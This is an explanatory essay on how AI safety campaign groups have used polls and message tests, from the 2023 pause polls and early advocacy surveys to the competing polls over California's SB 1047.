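# How AI safety campaigns have used message-testing results in practice

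## What is message testing, and how can one tell that a campaign used it?

Message testing means trying out versions of a message on a sample of people and comparing their responses. Election campaigns, charities and advertisers use it to learn which arguments move people, which words put them off, and which aspect of an issue to put first, which researchers call framing. For example, campaigners can argue for the same artificial intelligence (AI) law by opening with children who use chatbots, lost jobs or human extinction.

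Groups that campaign about the dangers of advanced AI have used polls and message tests since at least 2023. Some worry mostly about harms that people can already see, and others about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Their demands range from mandatory safety tests to a ban on superintelligence, which is AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Few members of the public have a settled view on any of this, so the wording of a question or an advert can matter a good deal. A campaign can therefore use research to choose its message, or it can choose the message first and then look for a number to support it.

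### The instruments

The simplest tool is a single opinion poll, which asks one sample about one wording and reports percentages. It gives a rough idea of how many people accept a statement as it stands, but it can't show what the wording contributed, because nobody in the sample saw any other. Campaigns can also use such polls to rank topics, though a ranking can look firmer than it is. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reported on 403 people in the United States who rated sixteen worries about AI, one at a time, in October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, clearly above the bottom twelve. Most of the worries below those three overlapped within the margin of error, including job loss (fourth) and autonomous weapons (sixth). A campaigner who chose jobs over weapons because of that order would be relying on a difference that a second sample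 might reverse.

A split-sample test deals with the wording problem. The pollster randomly divides the sample into groups, shows each group a different version, and compares the answers. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and everything else, so a gap too large for chance to explain must come from the wording. With small groups, it is hard to tell whether chance explains a gap. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people (20 of them friends and relatives) one of four short texts about AI risk, with 25 readers per text. Readers of a story about gradual loss of control reported the biggest shift in concern, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.24 for readers of an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally. However, the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18, where researchers usually want less than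 0.05). Wilson also relied on readers' own judgments of how much the text had moved them, and had no comparison group that read nothing.

In a forced choice, people must pick between two stated positions, so the result depends heavily on what the rival position is. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US group that polls on AI and favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban would last until research had proved such systems safe (*AI Toplines*, 2026). It won by 63 percent to 17 against "no regulation", but lost by 66 to 21 against "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security standards. The description of the ban hardly changed between the two questions. Organisations that want a ban and organisations that want standards could therefore each truthfully publish a majority for their position.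 The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the first result more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for a ban. That seems right, although this interpretation also suits the institute, whose preferred policy won in the second question.

The same survey included statements with no rival position. One combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, and 84 percent agreed. When the institute presented supporters' and critics' arguments before asking about government safety testing of AI models, 59 percent supported the testing. The topics differ, so the 25-point gap does not measure the effect of the format, but it does suggest why a campaign with a demand to defend might prefer agree-or-disagree statements.

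A randomised trial goes beyond a split sample of question wordings. One group sees the message, a control group sees nothing or something unrelated, and the researchers compare what the two groups then think or do. The most demanding trials measure actions, such as signing a petition or giving money, because agreeing with a survey question takes no effort. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies social movements, has tested messages about AI in a randomised trial. Election campaigns run many such trials, though they mostly measure opinions. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 respondents. The differences between adverts were small but meaningful. The archive was also unusually complete, with failures included as well as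 successes.

The last method is the dial test, a focus group whose members turn a dial to rate a message moment by moment as they hear it. It can show which sentence in a speech lowers listeners' ratings. The groups are small and not chosen to represent the country, so a dial test is weak evidence of how many people share a reaction. One was available to AI campaigners in the summer of 2026, when a research firm tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women for Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

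People sometimes mistake message tests for push polls, since both may put harsh claims to respondents. A push poll is presented as a poll but uses loaded questions to produce or spread a negative view. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) offers some signs for telling them apart. A real message test usually asks more than a few questions, mentions both sides, collects details such as age and party, and interviews 400 to 1,500 people. A push poll asks one or a few questions about a single target and may reach many thousands of people, because the calls themselves are a form of advertising. AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standard as any other poll, and asks whether they contain false or misleading statements.

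### A worked example: the pause polls of April 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest AI systems. On 3 April the polling firm YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine percent said they would.

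Critics objected that the question mentioned only people who favoured a pause. YouGov then tested three wordings on a split sample of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April: the bare question, the original, and the original plus a sentence from critics. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a survey of 2,444 adults that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April. Both sets of results describe opinion in April 2023 and should not be used as a measure of current opinion.

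| Pollster and date | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Over 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened AI's benefits | 60% | 20% |
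| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" technology leaders signed; other technology leaders disagreed | 51% | 25% |

(Elsey and Moss give YouGov's range as 58 to 61 percent; YouGov's own article has 57 for the bare question.)

In YouGov's second poll, mentioning the 1,000 signatories may have added four points, and the critics' sentence may have taken one away. Both differences could be due to chance, because each wording went to about 333 people, and chance alone can produce a gap of about seven points between groups of that size. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the wordings it tried.

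The larger change was in the original question, which drew 69 percent on 3 April and 61 percent a week later with the same wording. YouGov ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out. It also changed the order of the questions. In the first poll, people had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while in the second they had already worked through nine possible causes of human extinction. The second poll also sampled adult citizens rather than adults in general. Any of these differences could account for some of the eight-point drop.

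Elsey and Moss dropped the number of signatories from the question because a long list of eminent supporters can hint at the answer the pollster wants, which researchers call a demand effect. They also added an opposing view, attributed to "other technology leaders". The critics in YouGov's question had no stated standing and were set against a thousand named experts, so the opposing side may have carried more weight in the Rethink Priorities question. That could explain why a counterargument seemed to lower support by one point in YouGov's survey and by more in the Rethink Priorities survey.

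Some of the drop may have nothing to do with argument. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know, so 24 percent took no side, compared with about 20 percent in YouGov's second poll. If the neutral answer had drawn off supporters and opponents in proportion, the share in favour among people who took a side would have stayed the same, but it fell from 75 percent under YouGov's critics wording to 67 percent. A neutral answer that appealed mainly to lukewarm supporters could have lowered that share, but it could not by itself have raised opposition from 20 to 25 percent of the whole sample. Elsey and Moss also recruited through a different supplier, the online platform Prolific, and used a statistical model to adjust the sample to the US population. They say only that their more neutral framing "may" explain the lower figure. Wording, answer options, sample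 and method all changed at once, and their effects can't be separated without a split sample, which changes one thing at a time.

A list compiled by the research group AI Impacts includes another wording. The AI Policy Institute, polling through YouGov, asked voters about "a legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research, and 49 percent were in favour and 25 percent against. The mention of legal enforcement may have reduced support. Supporters outnumbered opponents under every wording, and a campaign could fairly say so. But in the same month, the writer of a press release could choose between "two thirds of Americans want a pause" and "half of Americans want a pause". Rethink Priorities made the more modest claim. Its September release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), gave the 51 percent together with the shares who opposed a pause or stayed neutral.

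### From draft to advert

Message testing for a campaign usually follows the same steps. Someone drafts several messages, and a pollster tries them on a sample and writes a memo that ranks them and recommends wording. The campaign uses the memo to write an advert, an open letter, a speech or a briefing for legislators, and often asks its spokespeople to repeat the chosen phrases, which is known as message discipline. *Forecasting Issue Elections through Message Testing* describes the pollster's questionnaire. The pollster asks for people's opinion before giving any arguments, then presents arguments one by one ("If you knew that…, would you favor or oppose…?") to find out which ones to use in advertising and debates. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* recommends several rounds of testing, from rough concepts to messages to finished adverts. Swayable sells such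 tests, so its praise for them should be discounted, but it also warns clients that testing cannot determine what they should stand for.

Different people handle each step of message testing. The advocacy group decides what it wants from the public or from lawmakers. The pollster writes the questionnaire and often buys respondents from a panel company. A creative agency makes the advert. A foundation or donor pays for the work, and may want evidence that the message works before paying for airtime. In AI campaigning these roles often overlap. The AI Policy Institute designs and runs its own surveys, using panels from the supplier Cint. A campaign group, an agency and a think tank jointly wrote the message test *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025).

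Most message-testing memos stay private, partly because a memo that ranks a campaign's arguments also lists the weak ones, which opponents could use. Respondents seldom learn who is paying for a poll either. AAPOR notes that legitimate firms often withhold the client's name because it could bias the answers. Good Morning America advises readers to treat any poll that a campaign releases as its best case, because campaigns typically keep the bad ones to themselves. Its example is the Republican candidate Bernie Moreno, whose favorable memo showed that he had been in a weaker position in an earlier, unreleased poll.

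Campaigns sometimes publish results from private message tests without identifying them as such. In 2010 the campaign of John Adler, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, released a memo that gave him a 17-point lead over his challenger. Monmouth University's *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 1* (2010) called it odd that only 3 percent of likely voters were undecided, when most of them probably could not name either candidate. According to *Adventures in Campaign Message Polling, part 2* (2010), the figures came from a message-testing survey and the memo presented them out of context.

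### What counts as evidence of use

A selection test is a message test that a campaign runs to choose between versions of its message before settling on the wording. A supporting poll is a poll that a campaign publishes to show that the public backs a demand it has already chosen. Documented use means that the campaign, or a reporter with access to it, has said that a test result shaped the wording or the choice of topic. One study can be both a selection test and a supporting poll, as when a campaign runs it privately to choose wording and later publishes the most favorable result.

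Dates can rule out a selection test but cannot establish that one took place. The pause letter appeared in March 2023 and the polls followed in April, so those polls cannot have guided the letter's wording, and any campaigner who quoted them in defence of the letter was using a supporting poll. Suppose, however, that a campaign had begun to demand an "off switch" for AI in July 2026, a month after the AI Policy Institute found 86 percent of likely voters in favour of one. The match would not show that the poll prompted the demand, because it could have other explanations. Computer scientists had discussed the problem under that name for years, and the institute itself cites a 2017 paper called *The Off-Switch Game*. The survey's other two control statements scored 82 and 84 percent, so almost any demand for control would have matched a popular item. Pollsters also tend to test demands that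 campaigners are already making, so the two will often overlap. The survey and the slogan might also both have been responses to the same news event.

A theme's absence from a campaign's adverts doesn't show whether the campaign used message testing either. The campaign may have dropped the theme because it tested badly, or may have read a memo reporting that it tested well and set the memo aside. A campaigner's essay in Dame Magazine (2021) gives one reason for setting aside favourable results, which is that tests on a captive audience show which frames are popular at present, while a message spreads only if committed supporters are willing to repeat it.

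The remaining evidence is testimony from people who were there, which needs some care. A campaign director may exaggerate the role of research to reassure a funder, or play it down because a message sounds less sincere once the audience knows that a focus group picked it. A pollster has an interest in claiming the credit. The strongest cases combine a dated test, a draft from before it, a changed text from after it, and someone inside the campaign who says that the test led to the change.

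## What did the first campaigns of 2023 test, and what did they then publish?

Shortly after the pause letter came out, Nik Samoylov, who ran a market research company, launched the Campaign for AI Safety with an online post asking for help from people in advertising, law, politics and public relations. At that point the campaign consisted of him and his wife. Over the next few months he surveyed people about billboards, arguments for a moratorium on AI development, and what to call very powerful AI.

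### Slogans and surveys at the Campaign for AI Safety

Samoylov seems to have settled on his goal before he tested anything. In the launch post he wrote that he generally agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He was dismayed that a question about Yudkowsky's argument had drawn laughter at a White House press conference. Several readers urged him to talk to people in the field before running a public campaign. He promised to consult, but added that he wanted progress on new AI capabilities stopped indefinitely by law, a view he had come to only a couple of weeks earlier.

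In *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, Samoylov told subscribers that he was spending the month on message testing so that he could write a handbook on how to communicate existential risk from AI and call for a moratorium. He planned to use surveys to test narratives that might convince people, and any subscriber could add one. He also linked to the results of a survey on billboards. The campaign had $2,073.24 in its account at the time.

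Some people who shared his worries were nervous about mass outreach of any kind. One reader of that newsletter warned that campaigners could accidentally do later efforts significant harm, but picked out narrative testing as the most exciting part of Samoylov's work. This reader saw testing as a precaution against saying the wrong thing to a large audience. Few others seem to have been doing it. In April 2023, Yanni asked for research on the subject in *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?* (2023) and suggested measuring, among other things, whether people remember a message and whether it gets them to act. Someone answered by pointing to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group.

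The Campaign for AI Safety's best documented test compared alternatives to "God-like AI", a phrase some writers use for systems vastly more capable than people. The campaign had already found that the phrase did not resonate well, especially with older people. Around the start of June, it reported a second round, which compared phrases on "agreeableness", apparently how readily people accepted the phrase, and on concern. The test did not measure memory or action. "Superintelligent AI species" and "AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds" were more agreeable than "godlike AI" but less concerning. "Uncontrollable AI" and "killer AI" were more concerning but less agreeable. No phrase with a similar meaning beat "godlike AI" on both measures.

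The test used two measures, and no phrase did best on both, so the results did not settle which one to use. A campaigner who mainly wanted to alarm people could have chosen "killer AI", and one who mainly wanted to be believed could have chosen the comparison with toddlers. The campaign kept "godlike AI" as "a decent working term", to use alongside others and especially with younger audiences. This counts as documented use because the campaign itself explained its decision by the results. However, the results did not show that the phrase was best. The campaign had begun to doubt it, and the test did not produce a replacement.

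The newsletter gave no scores or sample size, which matters most for its smallest finding, that the spelling "godlike AI" did better than "God-like AI". Changing a hyphen and a capital letter probably has a tiny effect, if any, and only a very large sample could distinguish such an effect from chance.

The same newsletter announced new billboards in San Francisco. Samoylov thanked Dee Kathuria, apparently a volunteer, for contributing the wording and the design formats, and didn't mention testing either. The earlier billboard survey may have influenced Kathuria's wording or the campaign's choice of design, but nothing in the newsletter confirms this.

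The radio advert has even less to do with message testing, although Samoylov called it a test. Two stations in Cairns, Australia, broadcast it for a month while he asked subscribers whether it was good. The one lesson he reported was his own observation that the script needed to mention AI in several places because some listeners tune in halfway through. That is useful for writing radio adverts, but it doesn't show which arguments persuade people.

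The campaign also petitioned parliaments and answered government consultations. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (Samoylov, 2023) reported that the campaign had responded on 20 June to the UK's policy paper on AI regulation, and that Samoylov's own petition to the Australian parliament had 53 signatures. That petition closed with 69, according to the campaign's July update. In August the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that the petition had gone to Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, and that a supporter's UK petition for a global moratorium had 38 signatures. Even if the surveys had found persuasive words, the campaign had too little reach to make much use of them. The handbook does not appear to have come out.

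### The Existential Risk Observatory's before-and-after surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory tested news coverage by other people. Alexia Georgiadis carried out its first study in December 2022, and *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) described it the following March. The Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each, recruiting Americans and Dutch residents through Prolific. Participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read one article or watched one video and answered the same questions again. The items included a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and opinion pieces in Vox and the Washington Post.

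On average, 40 percent of participants moved AI up their list or added it, ranging from 26 to 64 percent depending on the item. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos had more effect than articles. Women's views changed more than men's, and the views of people with a bachelor's degree changed more than those of people with other levels of education. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise.

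The study had no comparison group, so part of the gains may have come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The scoring also counted people who moved AI up the list as successes but those who moved it down as unaffected, so random changes of mind could only raise the success rate. When a reader raised a version of this point, Otto replied that the full paper also compared average changes, which do not have that problem.

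Another difficulty is that the Observatory tested whole articles and videos, so its results can't show which feature of a piece made it work. CNN's Hawking segment did especially well, and one commenter credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had done nothing remarkable, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. The segment may have worked because of Barrat, the medium, its length or the argument. A campaign could therefore use the results to choose which video to share, but not to decide what to write.

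The Observatory ran a second round in April 2023 with 350 Americans, again 50 per item, and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* gives these results:

| Item | Moved AI up or added it | Rise in mean estimate of extinction from AI | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
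| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets move people more. More than 80 percent of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time after seeing an item from them, compared with 55 and 62 percent for the two Fox items. The conclusion may be right, but the items differed in much more than their publisher. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky's article demanded a shutdown. With 50 people per item, chance can also produce a gap of about 19 points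 in the first column, so the ranking among the top items means little. To its credit, the Observatory published a result that was unflattering to its own work. The Time article co-written by Otto Barten, who runs the group, tied for the smallest rise in the extinction estimate, while Yudkowsky's, the most drastic article, produced the largest.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* reports this round's results on a pause. Before seeing any news item, 24 percent of participants said yes when asked whether AI labs should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Afterwards, 39 percent did. Support for a government moratorium if the labs did not act rose from 22 to 35 percent. YouGov's polls that month had found between 57 and 69 percent in favour of a six-month pause. The difference is probably due in good part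 to the Observatory offering "maybe" as an answer, which 37 percent chose before the news item.

The Observatory then grouped the maybes with the yeses and reported that most participants thought development beyond GPT-4 should be halted or "considered for a pause", with the share rising from 61 to 73 percent. If it had grouped the maybes with the noes instead, it could have reported that 61 percent did not back a pause even after seeing the coverage. The 15-point rise in yes answers alone is more informative, although it was measured minutes after participants saw the item and without a comparison group.

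In comments on both the moratorium post and the summary of the first study, Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the public, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. He also asked whether 300 people were enough to draw conclusions from. The Observatory replied that its sample was large enough to detect big changes. That answers his question about size but not his objection about who was in the sample.

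The Observatory ended the moratorium post by calling for research on narrative framing, and neither post on the second round reports any change to its own articles. It has since continued its tracking survey of public awareness. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, written more than five years after the group's founding, takes its headline figure from a survey of 300 Prolific participants. The figure is the share who listed AI, or something like "robots", among the three most likely causes of extinction. The comparable share was 6.9 percent in December 2022 and 12.3 percent in April 2023. The Observatory called this early rise 178 percent growth, but it was 78 percent, and the December figure came from Americans and Dutch people while the April figure came from Americans only.

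### PauseAI's strategy without tests

PauseAI organises protests for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its members demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in the spring of 2023 with a placard that read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all". PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells volunteers to defer to experts, use simple language, show emotion, stress uncertainty and inspire hope. The group says that much of the strategy derives from its values, and the document cites no test of wording.

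Several of these rules are still predictions about what persuades people. PauseAI claims that people first dismiss extinction as crazy talk, that showing emotion gives others permission to feel it, and that hopelessness stops people from acting. A message test could check each of these claims. The advice to lean on experts is compatible with the Observatory's results, since the Observatory thought professors and well-known figures might have helped the CNN, CNBC and Time items. Neither group says it borrowed the idea from the other.

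PauseAI has other rules that would apply whatever a test found. Volunteers may not say that AI *will* take over, because nobody can predict the future, so a slogan that promised certain doom would break the rules even if it scored best. PauseAI also bans "tactical self-censorship". It says that some organisations working on AI policy protect their credibility by hiding how worried they are or by not calling for policies they think necessary, and that if every group did this, nobody would be left to speak the truth. ControlAI, another campaign group, has a related rule against changing its message by audience. PauseAI uses polls differently. It recommends showing people surveys of experts and tells volunteers to point out that its proposal has broad public support, so any poll behind that claim is a supporting poll.

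### Weiss-Blatt's charge of manufactured panic

Before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, published two articles called "The AI Panic Campaign" criticizing the groups that tested messages. According to Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a newsletter summary of both, she argued that the Campaign for AI Safety, the Existential Risk Observatory and similar groups ran surveys to find out which narratives best convince people that AI will cause human extinction, then tailored messages to people's age, gender and politics. She gave the example that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. She also argued that the groups exaggerated the threat in the media and then proposed severe restrictions to governments, including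 limits on the computing power used to train AI. Ben's Bites cautioned that its summary reflected her point of view and that its own biases might have affected it.

The Campaign for AI Safety broke down its results by audience and recommended the phrase "godlike AI" especially for younger people. The Observatory counted a survey as successful when people came to think extinction more likely, and it reported that women and graduates were more receptive. Both groups posted their results on public forums, and the Campaign for AI Safety invited requests from anyone who wanted to know more.

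It is harder to show that the groups said things they didn't believe. Samoylov endorsed Yudkowsky's position and called for laws and treaties before his campaign ran its surveys, when it was two people with a new website. Barten had put his name to an article in Time arguing that uncontrollable AI looked more likely than ever. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng later attacked organisations that survey people for whatever messages will turn them against AI, but he also said that he respected those who sincerely fear extinction.

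A campaign can be sincere about its conclusion and still use inaccurate words. The Campaign for AI Safety scored phrases on agreeableness and concern, and did not report asking whether each one described the technology accurately. A campaign that selects phrases on concern alone will drift towards "killer AI", whether or not that best describes what it fears. In *Publications*, a list of her writings and press quotations, Weiss-Blatt describes "God-like AI" and "Superintelligence" as hyperbolic terms that distort public knowledge and lead to misguided policy. But the one time the Campaign for AI Safety published both its results and its decision, it passed over the two most frightening phrases.

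The party finding would matter most if Republicans and Democrats had received different accounts of the danger. "Dangerous AI", unlike "superintelligent AI", could describe a faulty self-driving car, so someone who heard only about dangerous AI might support a moratorium without realising what it was meant to prevent. Choosing a different word for the same claim is ordinary tact, but leaving out the claim for one party would mislead people. Neither group is known to have shown the two parties different versions of an advert. The known adverts were the billboards in San Francisco and the radio spot in Cairns, which reached whoever passed by or tuned in.

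Weiss-Blatt's case extends beyond these two small groups. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic* (2023), she wrote that the fear of extinction had taken over AI media coverage and regulation with the backing of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Its donors had put about half a billion dollars into the cause. On that view, a survey by a campaign with $2,000 matters because better-funded groups can copy the findings, and a public handbook would have made copying easy. But the wider fear also had other sources. *The AI Technopanic and its Effects*, her later report with Adam Thierer and Taylor Barkley for the Abundance Institute, describes the worldwide discussion that followed a Google engineer's 2022 claims about the chatbot LaMDA, before the Observatory had surveyed anyone.

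Much of the disagreement is about whether the risk is real, and a survey of which phrase worries people more cannot settle that. If extinction from AI is a fantasy, as Weiss-Blatt believes, message testing helps to spread false alarm, but if the risk is substantial, it helps people to understand a danger that most of them had not considered. Neither the Campaign for AI Safety nor the Observatory appears to have replied to her in public. She defended her argument on the podcast Keen On America, where the host, who began as a sceptic, conceded that her analysis "isn't entirely absurd".

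## How were polls used in the fight over California's SB 1047?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), the bill would have required developers to publish and follow a safety plan, take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, and be able to shut their models down. The state attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules and caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

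The bill's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (a research nonprofit), Encode Justice (a youth group) and Economic Security California Action (a progressive group). Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, the former US House Speaker.

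The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) did most of the polling. Daniel Colson founded it to press for government oversight of catastrophic risks from AI. Its press releases describe its mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI. It plans to use polls to get lawmakers to recognise it as an expert, and reasons that politicians have an incentive to slow AI down because most voters want that. It also says the field needs an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". AIPI's mission gives it a motive to word its questions so that the answers show public concern.

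### The polls

The first poll on the bill was David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The published summary names no client, but the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored it. AIPI then ran three statewide polls. It described the July poll in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* and the early August poll in *Poll*. Lovely reported the third, from later in August, without its dates or sample size.

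The Chamber of Commerce gave its poll to Politico's California newsletter shortly before the State Assembly voted on 28 August. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) is a memo describing the same poll. Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision, addressed it to "Interested Parties" and did not mention the Chamber, but Lovely named him as the Chamber's pollster, and the dates, question and results all match. CalChamber's *The People's Voice* (2024) shows that the Chamber hired Bold Decision again for its annual poll in November.

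In September, AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center research fellow who was sceptical of regulating AI, and published it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) describes a national poll that YouGov ran the same week for a co-sponsor of the bill.

| Sponsor | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents read or heard about the bill | Result |
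|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm (David Binder Research) | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | Safety tests and safeguards; no opposing argument in the published wording | 77% support |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability, then arguments for and against | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | The bill "as currently written" | 65% support, 25% oppose |
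| California Chamber of Commerce (Rosenblatt) | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | A new agency, fines for startups and companies leaving; no supporting argument | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| AIPI, as reported by The American Prospect | August, exact dates not given | Not given | Safety tests and liability | 70% support |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Protocols, audits and a state board, then arguments against and for | 62% support, 25% oppose |
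| Economic Security Project Action (YouGov) | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign | 80% said he should |

The polls offer only thin evidence that support for SB 1047 rose over time, although Lovely later wrote in an opinion piece for The Guardian that it had. AIPI's own three polls found support of 59, 65 and 70 percent, but AIPI put the margin of error at about five points for each of the first two, so chance could explain the difference between them. Opposition also rose from 20 to 25 percent between those two polls, while the share who were unsure fell by about half. If the series starts with Binder's poll and ends with the joint poll, support falls from 77 to 62 percent.

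### What the wording did

Binder told respondents that companies would have to test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release and add reasonable safeguards if a system could be used for purposes such as "creating biological weapons". The published description did not mention any costs or critics. Support rose from 77 to 82 percent after respondents learned more about the bill's main provisions.

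Rosenblatt told respondents that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". He added that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people said such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California. He gave no argument in favour of the bill. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, and had rated how important it was for California to lead the industry.

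In his summary, Rosenblatt wrote that voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions printed in the memo is about that. The concern appeared in the text he had given respondents to read.

Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He was right about the startups. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the range of developers covered among opponents' misstatements, and Lovely pointed out that $100 million was more than the estimated training cost of any known model. The Chamber's spokeswoman replied that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the text on financial penalties.

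The bill did propose a new agency, though the description exaggerated its role. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version established a state entity to oversee the development of these models. This entity, the Frontier Model Division, stayed in the bill until three days after Bold Decision finished its poll interviews, when Wiener removed it.

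Whether the Chamber's poll was a push poll depends on which part of the definition matters. It looks more like an ordinary survey by the signs that the American Association for Public Opinion Research gives, since Bold Decision interviewed about a thousand people and published a margin of error. But the question was loaded, and the Chamber released the result before the wording, so the newsletter could spread a negative number without the question. The poll also fails the association's standard on misleading statements in message tests. Even so, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill. A Democratic strategist who was not working on the bill told Lovely they were surprised that opposition was "only" 46 percent.

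AIPI's wording is open to a milder criticism. In July it described the bill in terms that are hard to object to, telling respondents that it would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". AIPI left the Frontier Model Division out of this description and put the supporters' arguments first, with cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples. It gave opponents a fair range of objections, including red tape, companies leaving the state and harm to small and open-source developers, but it also had them accuse the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made them sound less reasonable.

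The full questionnaire, published as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), also asked about eight elements of the bill separately, without giving arguments or costs. Seventy-four percent supported "safety measures" for advanced models, while the Frontier Model Division had the least support, at 53 percent. AIPI's press release selectively included the 74 percent figure and left out the 53 percent one. However, AIPI gave respondents the main arguments against the bill before asking for their overall view, whereas the Chamber gave them no arguments for it. The strategist called AIPI's "a much fairer question", but acknowledged that people could dispute its choice of arguments.

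### The joint poll

Opponents had dismissed the earlier favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them. The September poll was harder to dismiss this way because Colson and Ball had written the questions together. They described more of the bill than AIPI had in July, including the audits, the state board and the attorney general's power to bring civil actions. They also presented the opponents' case before the supporters'. Opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and safety research. Sixty-two percent of respondents supported the bill, including 53 percent of Republicans.

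This is the best estimate of how Californians responded to a balanced account of the bill, though it is only one account. Ball's main objection was about concentration of power, which may mean little to voters who have never heard of open-source AI. The Chamber's arguments about jobs and companies leaving are easier to understand. AIPI's July question included the claim about companies leaving, and 59 percent still favoured the bill, so that claim does not seem to have been decisive when respondents also heard the other side.

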